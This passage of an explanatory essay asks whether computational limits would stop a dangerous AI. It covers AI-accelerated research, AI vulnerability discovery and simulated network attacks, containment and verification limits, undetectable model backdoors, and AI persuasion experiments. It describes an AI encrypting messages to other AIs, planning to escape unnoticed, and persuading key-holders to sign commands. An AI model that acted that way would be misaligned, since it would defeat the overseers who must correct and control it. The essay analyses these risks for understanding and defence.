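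### Figures from inside the companies

Some of the most relevant evidence comes from AI companies themselves. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam describes a graph in which Anthropic reports that its models collaborate on or lead more than 90% of its research and development tasks. Naam points out that the same graph shows no tasks that AI completed entirely on its own.

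Naam puts more weight on OpenAI's records of its own research. Without human help, OpenAI's models finished only 86% of the shortest tasks, which would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimates that they succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, whereas in METR's tests Claude Mythos Preview succeeded that often on three-hour coding tasks. This is good evidence that tests exaggerate how long AI can work unaided on real research. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the models and tasks differ, and a researcher may step in when the model would have succeeded anyway. Naam concludes that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

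In November METR published the first detailed assessment by outsiders, after its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

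Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index favours tasks whose results are easy to check and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Overall, METR would not be surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defending the removal on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster.

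Even if the pace has doubled, the loop may not be sustaining itself. Suppose that extra staff and chips would by themselves raise a model's score by one point. If the loop is half as strong as it must be to sustain itself, that point leads to another half point, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two points. Progress is then twice as fast, but only while people keep adding staff and chips.

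The same sum gives a rough check on the other estimates. Cunningham and colleagues' figures put the loop at about 0.6 of the required strength, which would eventually make progress about 2.4 times as fast. A loop with a tenth to a fifth of the required strength would speed progress up by only 11 to 25%. METR's finding, which came out after Naam's essay, therefore suggests that he underestimated the loop's strength, unless the true speed-up is near the bottom of METR's range or AI caused less of it than METR thinks.

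A self-sustaining loop would also double the pace of progress before accelerating further, so one measurement isn't enough to distinguish it from a weaker loop. A few more years of data might be enough, because if inputs kept growing steadily, a weaker loop would settle at a new pace while a self-sustaining one would keep accelerating.

### A rate of return

No theorem gives the value of *k*. Naam borrowed his exponents from problems such as modelling molecules and finding the shortest route, but the hardness results for such problems mostly concern finding exact answers in the worst cases. An AI only has to find a design better than the current one to keep the loop going. Physics and the available data limit how far it can improve. Within those limits, progress depends on how much improvement a given amount of research produces, which people can only discover by measuring.

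Additional effort in AI research may well yield poor returns. In farming and chip-making, steady progress has taken ever more research. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion summarises, estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find too. Diminishing returns affect human and AI researchers equally, but the owners of AI systems have more ways to compensate, because they can copy the systems and run them faster.

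Poor returns would make some catastrophe scenarios less likely, especially those in which an AI goes from human level to far beyond it in a few days, but they would not keep AI at human level. If one unit of time in the table is a year, a system that starts out as good as its makers at AI research becomes ten times better in 18 years when *k* is 2, and in a little over two years when *k* is 1. The slower pace would give people about 16 more years to find faults and agree on rules.

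## Finding flaws in software and proving there are none

In 1951, the American logician Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem that limits the search for faults in programs, including AI systems and software that an AI might attack. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, meaning the output it gives for each input. One such property is printing a customer's password in response to some input. Rice proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program has the property.

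The proof shows that a perfect tester for such a property could be used to solve the halting problem. Suppose a tester could always tell whether a program squares the number it receives. To find out whether a program *P* stops on an input *x*, someone could write a new program that takes a number *n*, runs *P* on *x*, ignores the result and then outputs *n*². The new program squares numbers if *P* stops, but never outputs anything if *P* runs forever. Testing the new program would therefore reveal whether *P* stops, which no program can do for every *P* and *x*. A similar construction works for any other property of this kind.

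One consequence is that nobody can build a perfect security scanner, a tool that would examine any program and list its faults without missing one or raising a false alarm. Real scanners miss some faults, raise some false alarms, or decline to answer when they are unsure. (Strictly speaking, a perfect scanner for computers with finite memory would be hopelessly slow, not impossible.)

### Why attackers have the easier question

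Whether some input makes a program print a password is a semi-decidable question. A search can run the program on the first input for one step, then on the first two inputs for two steps each, then on the first three for three steps each, and so on. This keeps the search from getting stuck on an input that makes the program run forever. The search will eventually find an input that makes the program print the password if one exists, but it will never end if none does.

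No search can confirm every "no" in the same way. If one could, we could run it alongside the search that confirms every "yes", and one of the two would always finish. That would decide the question for every program, which Rice's theorem proves is impossible.

A defender who wants a guarantee has to prove that a program has no flaws, while an attacker only has to find one. The theorem therefore rules out a general method that defenders would like to have but attackers don't need.

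In practice, nobody searches in the order described above. If only one of 2^64 possible inputs triggers a fault, a computer testing a million inputs per second would take 585,000 years to try them all, but a programmer reading the code might notice the fault in a minute. Attackers and defenders both rely on heuristics like this, and the theorem doesn't limit how good the heuristics can get. An AI could miss most of the flaws in a program and still be a very dangerous attacker, as long as it found one before the defenders fixed it.

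### Flaws that AI systems have found

In November 2026, OpenAI described a search of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system used in Android phones and much of the cloud. The kernel has more than 40 million lines of code. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, an unreleased model found 948 distinct flaws that could give an intruder greater control over a machine, though nobody knows how many it missed. Linux's maintainers had already fixed 61 of the 948. OpenAI also drafted repairs. The search cost about $1.21 million, or roughly $1,300 per flaw.

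A claimed flaw still needs confirming. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Stanislav Fort writes in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reported five problems in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and that only one was a real vulnerability, of low severity. He adds that curl has since had a record wave of 12 confirmed vulnerabilities. Fort's company, AISLE, competes with Anthropic at finding flaws, so he has an interest in playing down Anthropic's results.

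Finding flaws now outpaces fixing them. When Anthropic described Mythos Preview's abilities, it said that over 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found with the model were still unpatched. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, report that the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. They also cite a series of outages, including at Microsoft and the US Federal Aviation Administration, as a sign that hurried repairs are breaking things.

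Defenders can use the same AI systems, and they often see the source code first. But they have to test each repair and install it on every affected machine. During that time, an attacker who knows about the flaw can exploit it.

### Attacks on simulated networks

Breaking into a whole company usually takes a chain of steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated company networks for models to attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The table shows this result and later ones.

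| Simulated network | Model | Reported in 2026 | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | July, updated August | 1 of 10 |
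| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

The May results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. The two models it tested in May exceeded that trend. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI made and planned to release for anyone to download and run. By August, four closed models had also completed The Last Ones, the best in 7 of 10 attempts.

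In The Last Ones, the designers planted a route for the attacker to find. Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy took five months to build, and AISI expected it to last much longer, Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing to solve it, and its fastest run took just over five hours. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design without finding a complete route to the target, according to a second-hand report in Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

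The comparison isn't fair, so it is weaker evidence of headroom above human experts than it looks. Mathur says in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a mistake in setting up the network gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models therefore attacked a weaker version of the design the NCSC had reviewed.

The models began all these tests with a foothold inside the network, and no security team was trying to stop them. OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards that restrict the public versions of its models. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh says the Zero Energy results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He adds that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

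Evaluators also disagree about how far the results extend. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cyber ability if, without human help, the model can create working attacks on many well-defended, critical real-world systems, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's decision to give both Astra models that rating. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation from September, found that the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

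A security team could make a large difference because a long attack gives it many chances to notice the attacker, who must go undetected at every step. If defenders had an independent 5% chance of noticing each of 32 steps, an attacker would get through unnoticed only 19% of the time. But detection helps only if defenders respond before the attack is finished, and machines that carry out an attack in hours leave them less time.

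### Encryption

Encryption is the clearest case in which an attacker may need to do something that a limit on computation forbids. Suppose a computer as cold as empty space tried every key of a 256-bit cipher and erased one bit per key. By Landauer's principle, it would use at least 3×10^54 joules, about what 25 billion stars like the Sun give off in their lifetimes. A reversible computer could avoid this energy use, but it would still have to try the keys. A quantum computer would need only about 2^128 steps, which is still far out of reach.

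Before two computers can use a cipher like this, they need to agree on a secret key, often over a line that others can tap. For this they use *public-key encryption*, which relies on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. In the RSA system, for example, a computer multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the result. Anyone who could work out the two primes from the result could read the messages. In 2020, a team of mathematicians found the two primes for a 250-digit number, using about 2,700 years of processor time. Many RSA keys in use today have 617 digits.

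Nobody has proved that finding prime factors is intractable. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would probably not show it, since few experts think the problem is NP-hard. A large quantum computer could find prime factors quickly, so engineers are switching to cryptography based on other problems, which they believe quantum computers can't solve quickly. A superintelligence might discover a fast way to find prime factors on an ordinary computer. No one has found one in decades of trying, which is good evidence, though not proof, that none exists.

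One old method, the one-time pad, needs no such assumption. The sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message and use it only once. Unlimited computing power would not help an eavesdropper, because every possible message of that length has an equally likely key that would produce the same encrypted text. People seldom use the method because they would have to deliver such long keys secretly in advance.

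Thieves and spies usually get at encrypted data without solving the mathematical problem that protects it. Gwern cites documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which show that the US National Security Agency (NSA) obtained keys by theft or legal order, tampered with computers in the post and exploited faults in encryption software. He concludes that the exact difficulty of the mathematics is "often among the least of the factors determining the security of a system".

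A cipher can be unbreakable while the program that implements it contains a flaw that an AI can find. Heartbleed, which researchers disclosed in 2014, was a missing check in OpenSSL, a program that encrypts much of the web's traffic. It let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, sometimes including its keys. AI systems have since found other flaws in OpenSSL. Fort says that one OpenSSL release in April 2026 credited AISLE with finding five vulnerabilities and Anthropic with finding one.

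Even so, encryption gives people a useful defence against a more intelligent opponent. A weapon or a power station could be set to obey only commands that carry a valid digital signature. If the system worked as designed, an AI without the signing key could not forge a command. It would have to steal the key, find a fault in the system, or get someone who held the key to sign the command.

### Can a program test whether an AI is harmful?

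The same kinds of limit affect people who have to judge an AI. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that no overseer could reliably predict whether a superintelligent machine would harm people. Their proof uses the halting problem:

1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Run *T* in isolation, so that it cannot hurt anyone by itself.
2. Write a second program, HaltHarm, that runs *T* on *I* and, if *T* stops, does something harmful.
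3. HaltHarm is then harmful exactly when *T* stops on *I*.
4. A test that could recognise harm in every program would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such test exists.

"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" defines a machine as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. The strategy needs a test for harm, and no algorithm can perform that test correctly for every program, so the paper concludes that containment is "in principle, impossible".

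The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends on the words "lets it act otherwise". An overseer willing to stop some harmless programs does not need a perfect test. The overseer could run nothing at all or, more usefully, run only programs that someone has shown to be harmless.

An overseer can also sometimes prevent harm without predicting it. In the case of HaltHarm, an overseer who didn't know whether *T* would stop could run HaltHarm anyway and block the harmful action if the program reached it. This works because the harmful action is a single, labelled step. A real AI might do harm through a series of steps that each looked innocent, and the overseer might recognise the danger too late. Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem doesn't establish how often that would happen.

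They also compare the overseer's task to the busy beaver problem, which in one version asks how long a Turing machine with a given number of states can run before it stops. No algorithm can answer this for every number of states. When they wrote, nobody knew the answer even for five states. In 2024, an international group of volunteers proved that it is 47,176,870 steps and checked the proof by computer. But researchers have found a six-state machine where whether it ever stops depends on an arithmetic question that nobody knows how to answer, so even a very small program can be too hard to judge.

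Alfonseca and colleagues accept that undecidability has not made ordinary software unusable. People confidently run phone apps without proof that the apps won't start a nuclear war, and their confidence is justified. But Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that it would be justified for a superintelligence, whose behaviour would be much harder to anticipate.

### Programs that come with proofs

Engineers can write a program in a way that lets them prove it safe, so they do not have to judge arbitrary programs. Suppose a program starts at 0 and keeps adding or subtracting 2, as its user chooses, and that reaching 7 would be a disaster. Testing could never rule this out, because there are infinitely many sequences of choices. But 0 is even, and adding or subtracting 2 keeps an even number even, so the program can never reach 7.

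Programmers call a fact like this an *invariant*. It is true at the start and stays true after every step. No method can find a suitable invariant for every safe program, but once someone has written a full proof, a short program can check it line by line. Writing and checking such proofs is called *formal verification*.

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel. A kernel controls which programs can use which parts of a computer, and a microkernel does only the essential part of that work. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues give its size as 8,700 lines of the programming language C and 600 of assembly code, which is closer to the processor's own instructions. According to the seL4 project, its proofs establish three things for versions that run on certain processors:

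- The machine code does what the specification describes and nothing more.
- Programs cannot change data without permission.
- Programs cannot read data without permission.

Heiser (2026), one of seL4's creators, calls the kernel "bug-free in a strong sense (subject to assumptions)". seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists those assumptions, including that the hardware works correctly and that about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors contain no mistakes. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, explains that the proof about reading data also leaves out timing. A program might therefore learn a secret from how long an operation takes. In 2018, researchers showed that many common processors leaked data through such timing differences. A proof also covers only what its authors stated, so if the specification permits something dangerous, the kernel may do it.

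Labor is another obstacle. The original proof took about 20 person-years, and at the same rate per line, verifying the whole Linux kernel would take some 90,000. AI systems that write formal proofs could greatly reduce this work, which would help defenders more than attackers.

A typical neural network does a fixed amount of calculation for each output, so the halting problem is not an obstacle to verifying it. Neural networks are still harder to verify than kernels. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved safety properties of collision-avoidance networks for drones, each with 300 artificial neurons. They also showed that the general problem is NP-hard, and today's leading models are vastly larger. Nobody knows how to write "does not harm people" as a mathematical property of a model's output either, since harm can depend on who uses the output. For example, the same list of addresses might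 help a charity or a burglar.

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that verification would be useless for a superintelligence, because it works only for restricted programs and inputs, while a superintelligence would take in the state of the world. They may be right about verifying the AI itself, but engineers can verify the software around it. A verified kernel like seL4 could stop an AI from using a network connection without permission, if the assumptions behind the kernel's proof held. People could also ask an AI for a program and a proof that it is correct, then check the proof without trusting the AI. Neither precaution controls what people do after they read an AI's advice.

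### Limits on the overseers

Intractability can also make an AI harder to inspect. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues showed that someone who trains a model can hide a backdoor in it that makes it misbehave on inputs carrying a secret signal. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, an inspector who could only try inputs and see the results would not find the backdoor with any practical amount of testing. An AI could likewise encrypt its messages to other AIs, and its overseers would be no more able to break the cipher than anyone else.

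An AI would sometimes need a guarantee itself. If it planned to escape unnoticed, it might want to be sure that its overseers had set no hidden alarm, and it would have no general method of ruling one out. But it could take the risk, or wait until it had learned more. People who want to know that a powerful AI is safe before they release it need to establish that it will never do serious harm. Good behaviour in any number of tests would not prove this, although one harmful act would disprove it. Anyone reassured that no program can solve the halting problem must also accept that, for the same reason, no program can certify every safe AI as safe and reject every dangerous one.

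## Predicting and persuading people

An AI that cannot forge a digital signature might still persuade the person who holds the key to sign. Many stories of AI catastrophe include a step like this, in which a machine talks people into helping it or correctly guesses what they will do. Some doubters reply that human behaviour is too chaotic for that. Whether they are right depends on what the AI would have to do:

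- *Exact prediction* means knowing in detail what a particular person will say or do.
- *Mass persuasion* means changing the average opinion or behaviour of a large group, without knowing who in it will change.
- *Steering* means leading a particular person towards a goal by watching how they respond and adjusting.

### Chaos in the brain

One way to manipulate someone would be to simulate their brain, try thousands of messages on the copy, and send the person whichever worked best. AI Impacts argues that this is impossible because the copy would soon stop behaving like the original. Its *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects evidence that parts of the brain are chaotic, like the weather. In one network of guinea-pig neurons, uncertainty doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. In recordings of the whole human brain during an epileptic seizure, it doubled every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

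If ordinary thinking were as chaotic as a seizure, an error in the AI's copy of a person would double every half second, or 1,200 times in a ten-minute conversation. To stay accurate until the end, the copy would have to start with an error about 10^361 times smaller than the largest one the AI could tolerate. Making the copy 1,000 times more precise would extend the forecast by about five seconds.

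Researchers disagree about whether recordings of normal brain activity show chaos or random noise, though AI Impacts points out that either would make prediction harder. Some brain activity is clearly regular. In rabbits, the neurons that process smells fire chaotically until the animal meets a smell it has learned, then settle into a repeating pattern specific to that smell. The human retina responds regularly to a light that flashes fewer than nine times a second, but chaotically when the rate rises above about 15.

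AI Impacts claims only that some aspects of human behaviour are inherently unpredictable. Others may be predictable because they depend on parts of the brain that are not behaving chaotically, or on averages that stay stable while the details vary. People also predict one another by imagining themselves in each other's place, which works because human brains are alike. You can be fairly sure that a colleague will come to work on Monday without knowing what they will say there.

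An AI trying to manipulate someone could get round this problem if the person's responses were stable on average. It could run an imperfect copy of the person's brain many times from slightly different starting states, as weather forecasters do with their models, and choose the message that persuaded the copy most often. AI Impacts doubts that this would work, since the possible responses might be too varied to sample and the odds might themselves change chaotically. In any case, no such copy exists. By 2023 researchers had not simulated even a 302-neuron worm well enough to reproduce its behaviour, partly for lack of funding.

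### Language models as stand-ins

A cheaper method is to ask a language model to answer as a particular person would. Companies already use such "synthetic users" to test surveys and advertisements. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models basic facts about real people, such as their age, sex and education, and asked for each person's answers to survey questions. Ten questions came from a survey of Americans and 16 from a survey of 63 countries, with about 100 people per question. They compared the models' answers with a lookup table of the most common answer among real people with the same characteristics.

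The best models only matched the table on the American questions. On the international ones, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than this kind of simple prediction. The models reproduced the overall spread of answers reasonably well, but they exaggerated the differences between groups. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. When Chen and colleagues used the models to decide which group to target, the models chose the wrong one in half of the American cases and most of the international ones, and more capable models did no better.

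Giving a model more information about each person improves its predictions less than one might expect. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), researchers built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the recorded attributes of one real European, and compared their answers to 15 questions about attitudes with those of the real people. The correlation was 0.26 for one model and 0.28 for another, and even the higher figure means that the synthetic answers account for only about 8% of the variation in the real ones. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026), Jia, Sharma and colleagues also gave models people's answers to earlier surveys. This improved the match with the distribution of answers across the group, but predictions about individuals remained limited.

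Low average errors can hide this weakness. If most people score between 40 and 60 on a personality test, a model that guesses 50 for everybody will be within 10 points for most of them, even though its guesses reflect nothing about the individual. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that many models behaved much like this when inferring people's personalities from their writing.

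These failures are more likely to have happened because the models lacked the relevant facts or used them badly than because of chaos, since people's views on banks do not change from one moment to the next. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a model the transcript of a two-hour interview with each of about 1,000 Americans. The model reproduced the participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did two weeks later. An AI with years of someone's messages might do better, though it could not predict their exact words.

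### Competing with debate champions

An AI doesn't need to predict individuals to persuade a large group. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, and published their plans before collecting data. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a policy for the UK on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI, a human persuader or, for comparison, a chatbot that discussed something non-political. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Afterwards, participants rated the policy again.

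The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points more than the non-political chat did. The table shows how the human persuaders compared.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
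| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The second-to-last row comes from a separate calculation, which put the AI's lead over the uncoached debaters at 6.0 points. The debaters had helped to choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours at the researchers' expense and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. No individual persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

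In the fourth experiment, 2,888 participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Conversations with 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence compared with a non-political chat. Conversations with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

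The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI reply about as slowly and briefly as a debater, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. The claims didn't have to be true, and participants were largely unable to tell which were false. The restriction changed both speed and length, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

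None of these experiments required a copy of anyone's brain, which fits AI Impacts' suggestion that emulating the victim would not be the way to reach the upper limit of manipulation. AI Impacts also suggested that this limit might be fairly low. The experiments count against the idea that skilled people are already near it, at least in typed conversation, but they don't show how high it is.

### Steering one person

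A persuader can correct errors during a conversation, but the corrections have to come faster than the errors grow. AI Impacts calculates that completely controlling a brain would take more than one correction per second, some of them at the scale of atoms and inside the skull, which nobody could do by talking.

But a swindler does not need complete control. In early 2024, criminals used AI-generated video of senior colleagues to deceive an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong, who sent them about $25 million. They didn't have to predict the employee's exact words or neural activity to get the money. Beliefs and intentions usually last for minutes at least, which gives a persuader time to notice an objection and answer it.

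Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments are better evidence of the AI's average effect on opinion than of its ability to steer particular people. Among participants who at first opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. More than half of the initial opponents who talked to the AI therefore still did not support the policy, and the researchers did not choose particular people whom the AI had to persuade. They also did not compare the conversations with a fixed text, so we can't tell how much the AI gained by responding to what people wrote.

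### How long persuasion lasts, and what it costs to give in

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 people who answered the policy questions, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. When the participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. Repeated conversations might sustain or increase an effect, but these experiments did not test that.

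The participants also had little to lose by giving in. Changing their rating of a policy had no consequences for them, and a donor could lose at most £1. They had volunteered for paid research and were talking to strangers, and nobody told them whether their partner was human. An AI trying to persuade a guard to open a gate would be asking the guard to risk dismissal or prison, perhaps after colleagues had warned the guard about such requests.

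The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman doubted that an AI could become a master manipulator because of such resistance. They wrote that anyone who has tried to talk a child out of a toy or a dog out of a bone knows how little superior intelligence helps. The experiments show that their doubt goes too far for opinions people hold loosely, but it may still be right about things people badly want to keep.

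### Does intelligence help less over long horizons?

Their main argument concerns planning. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, accept that AI may come to surpass people in many technical fields, including hacking and software engineering. They nevertheless doubt that an AI with its own long-term goals could take control from humanity, for roughly these reasons:

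1. The further ahead anyone looks, the less predictable a complex society becomes, until the best analyst does no better than someone with a few simple rules.
2. An AI's superior intelligence therefore gives it a large advantage in work that people can judge soon after it is done, such as designing a bridge, and a small one in running a company or a country for years.
3. An AI that tried to take over would face people who had other AIs to help them with the short-term work.
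4. It would therefore have no decisive advantage.

Barak and Edelman compare two hypothetical firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI. They expect the second firm to have little if any advantage.

As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite the intelligence tests that Swedish men took when they enlisted for military service. The scale runs from 1 to 9, with an average of about 5. Doctors averaged 7.4, economists 7.0, and lawyers and political scientists 6.8. Members of parliament averaged 6.4, mayors 6.2, and chief executives between 5.8 in small firms and 6.7 in large ones. The heads of large firms earned three times as much as doctors, so Barak and Edelman think it implausible that firms would have failed to hire cleverer leaders if doing so would have helped them much.

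The figures only weakly support the argument. Swedish universities choose medical students by their school grades, so doctors' high scores partly reflect how they were selected. Chief executives of bigger firms also scored higher than those of smaller ones, which is evidence against the argument because they presumably have more people and longer plans to manage. The army rated leadership as well, and the heads of large firms scored 6.8, above doctors at 6.5 and economists at 5.9. Employers may accept somewhat less intelligence in exchange for other talents, an explanation AI Impacts also suggests. And we can learn little about a machine far outside the human range by comparing people with each other.

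AI Impacts also objects to the reasoning. When detailed prediction fails, a planner has to rely on rules of thumb, but finding good ones and knowing when to use them are difficult skills. Chaos makes each further gain in intelligence less useful, but it doesn't make the best possible performance easy to reach. Many things people do badly are not inherently unpredictable, so AI Impacts expects a superintelligence to keep some advantage, though perhaps a smaller one than people imagine. A reader of the essay added that Barak and Edelman's argument fails if an AI finds even one kind of long-range plan at which it beats people.

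### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting contests test part of this argument, because entrants give probabilities for events such as elections and new laws. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), which runs such contests, said that professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI might overtake them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had matched "superforecasters", the most accurate human forecasters, on its own changing set of questions. On 5 September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, with other AIs second and fifth.

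Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI firms, explains that parity here means the two groups' results were statistically indistinguishable. The writer compares the cup to an exhibition rather than a strict contest between humans and machines. In this account, the machines' strength is how much research they can do. An AI can do in half an hour what would take the writer a week. The firm's agent read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents for one question, and monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans for another.

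Forecasting skill matters well beyond the next few weeks. In a study published in 2015, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. To predict five times as far ahead in a simple chaotic system, a superforecaster would need a starting error of a hundred-thousandth of what they could tolerate if the ordinary forecaster's were a tenth. Better judgement is a more believable explanation than such a large gain in precision, which suggests that chaos was not what limited the ordinary forecasters at 60 days.

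Barak and Edelman could reply that 300 days is a short time for a company or a country, and that AI has so far only matched the best people. They could also point out that a planner needs to know how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, not just who will win. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute had found about a year earlier that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions like this. Experts there expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. Even a good conditional forecast may show only that two events tend to occur together, but a planner has to know whether one would cause the other.

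### Which ability would a catastrophe need?

Chaos limits exact prediction more clearly than it limits the other two abilities. This limit would defeat a plan like the boxed AI's, which relied on one remark to set off a long chain of events. It would not prevent an AI from spreading propaganda, stealing passwords by deception or recruiting helpers, since people already do all of these without knowing exactly how anyone will react.

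To sway an election, an AI would have to shift voters' views on average, and the experiments suggest that one conversation per person might not be enough. If a tenth of voters each had a conversation that moved them by 1.9 points in the long run, the average across all voters would move by 0.19 points. That could matter in a very close election, but people who change their opinion about a policy may not change their vote. The AI would also have to get millions of people to talk to it for a quarter of an hour, and rival campaigns could use AI as well.

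An attacker can often get into an organisation through any one of many people. Suppose an AI contacted 1,000 employees and had an independent 1% chance of persuading each of them to reveal a password. The chance that at least one would do so is 99.996%, even though the AI could not predict which. In practice the chances are not independent, because the first employee to become suspicious can warn the others.

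Steering matters most when one particular person controls something dangerous. Chaos does not rule out steering that person, but no experiment described here shows that an AI could reliably steer someone against their strong interests. An organisation can make this harder by requiring two named people to approve a dangerous action. If the AI had a 1% chance of persuading each person, and persuading one made the other no easier to persuade, its chance of getting both approvals would be one in 10,000.

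## Designing new technology without perfect simulation

Some imagined catastrophes depend on a technology that nobody has built yet, and an AI would have to develop it first. The argument from limits takes its most practical form here:

1. No simulation of the physical world is perfect.
2. An AI that designs something new must therefore test it.
3. Tests take time, money, equipment and, for now, human help.
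4. People can notice the tests or refuse to help with them.
5. So an AI could not develop a decisive technology quickly or in secret.

In *Why Artificial Superintelligence May Be Fundamentally Impossible*, La Forte's example of a new material covers the first two steps. He adds that even very good advice from an AI would take effect slowly. If an AI proposed a way to stop climate change, people would still have to debate the plan, approve it and carry it out over many years.

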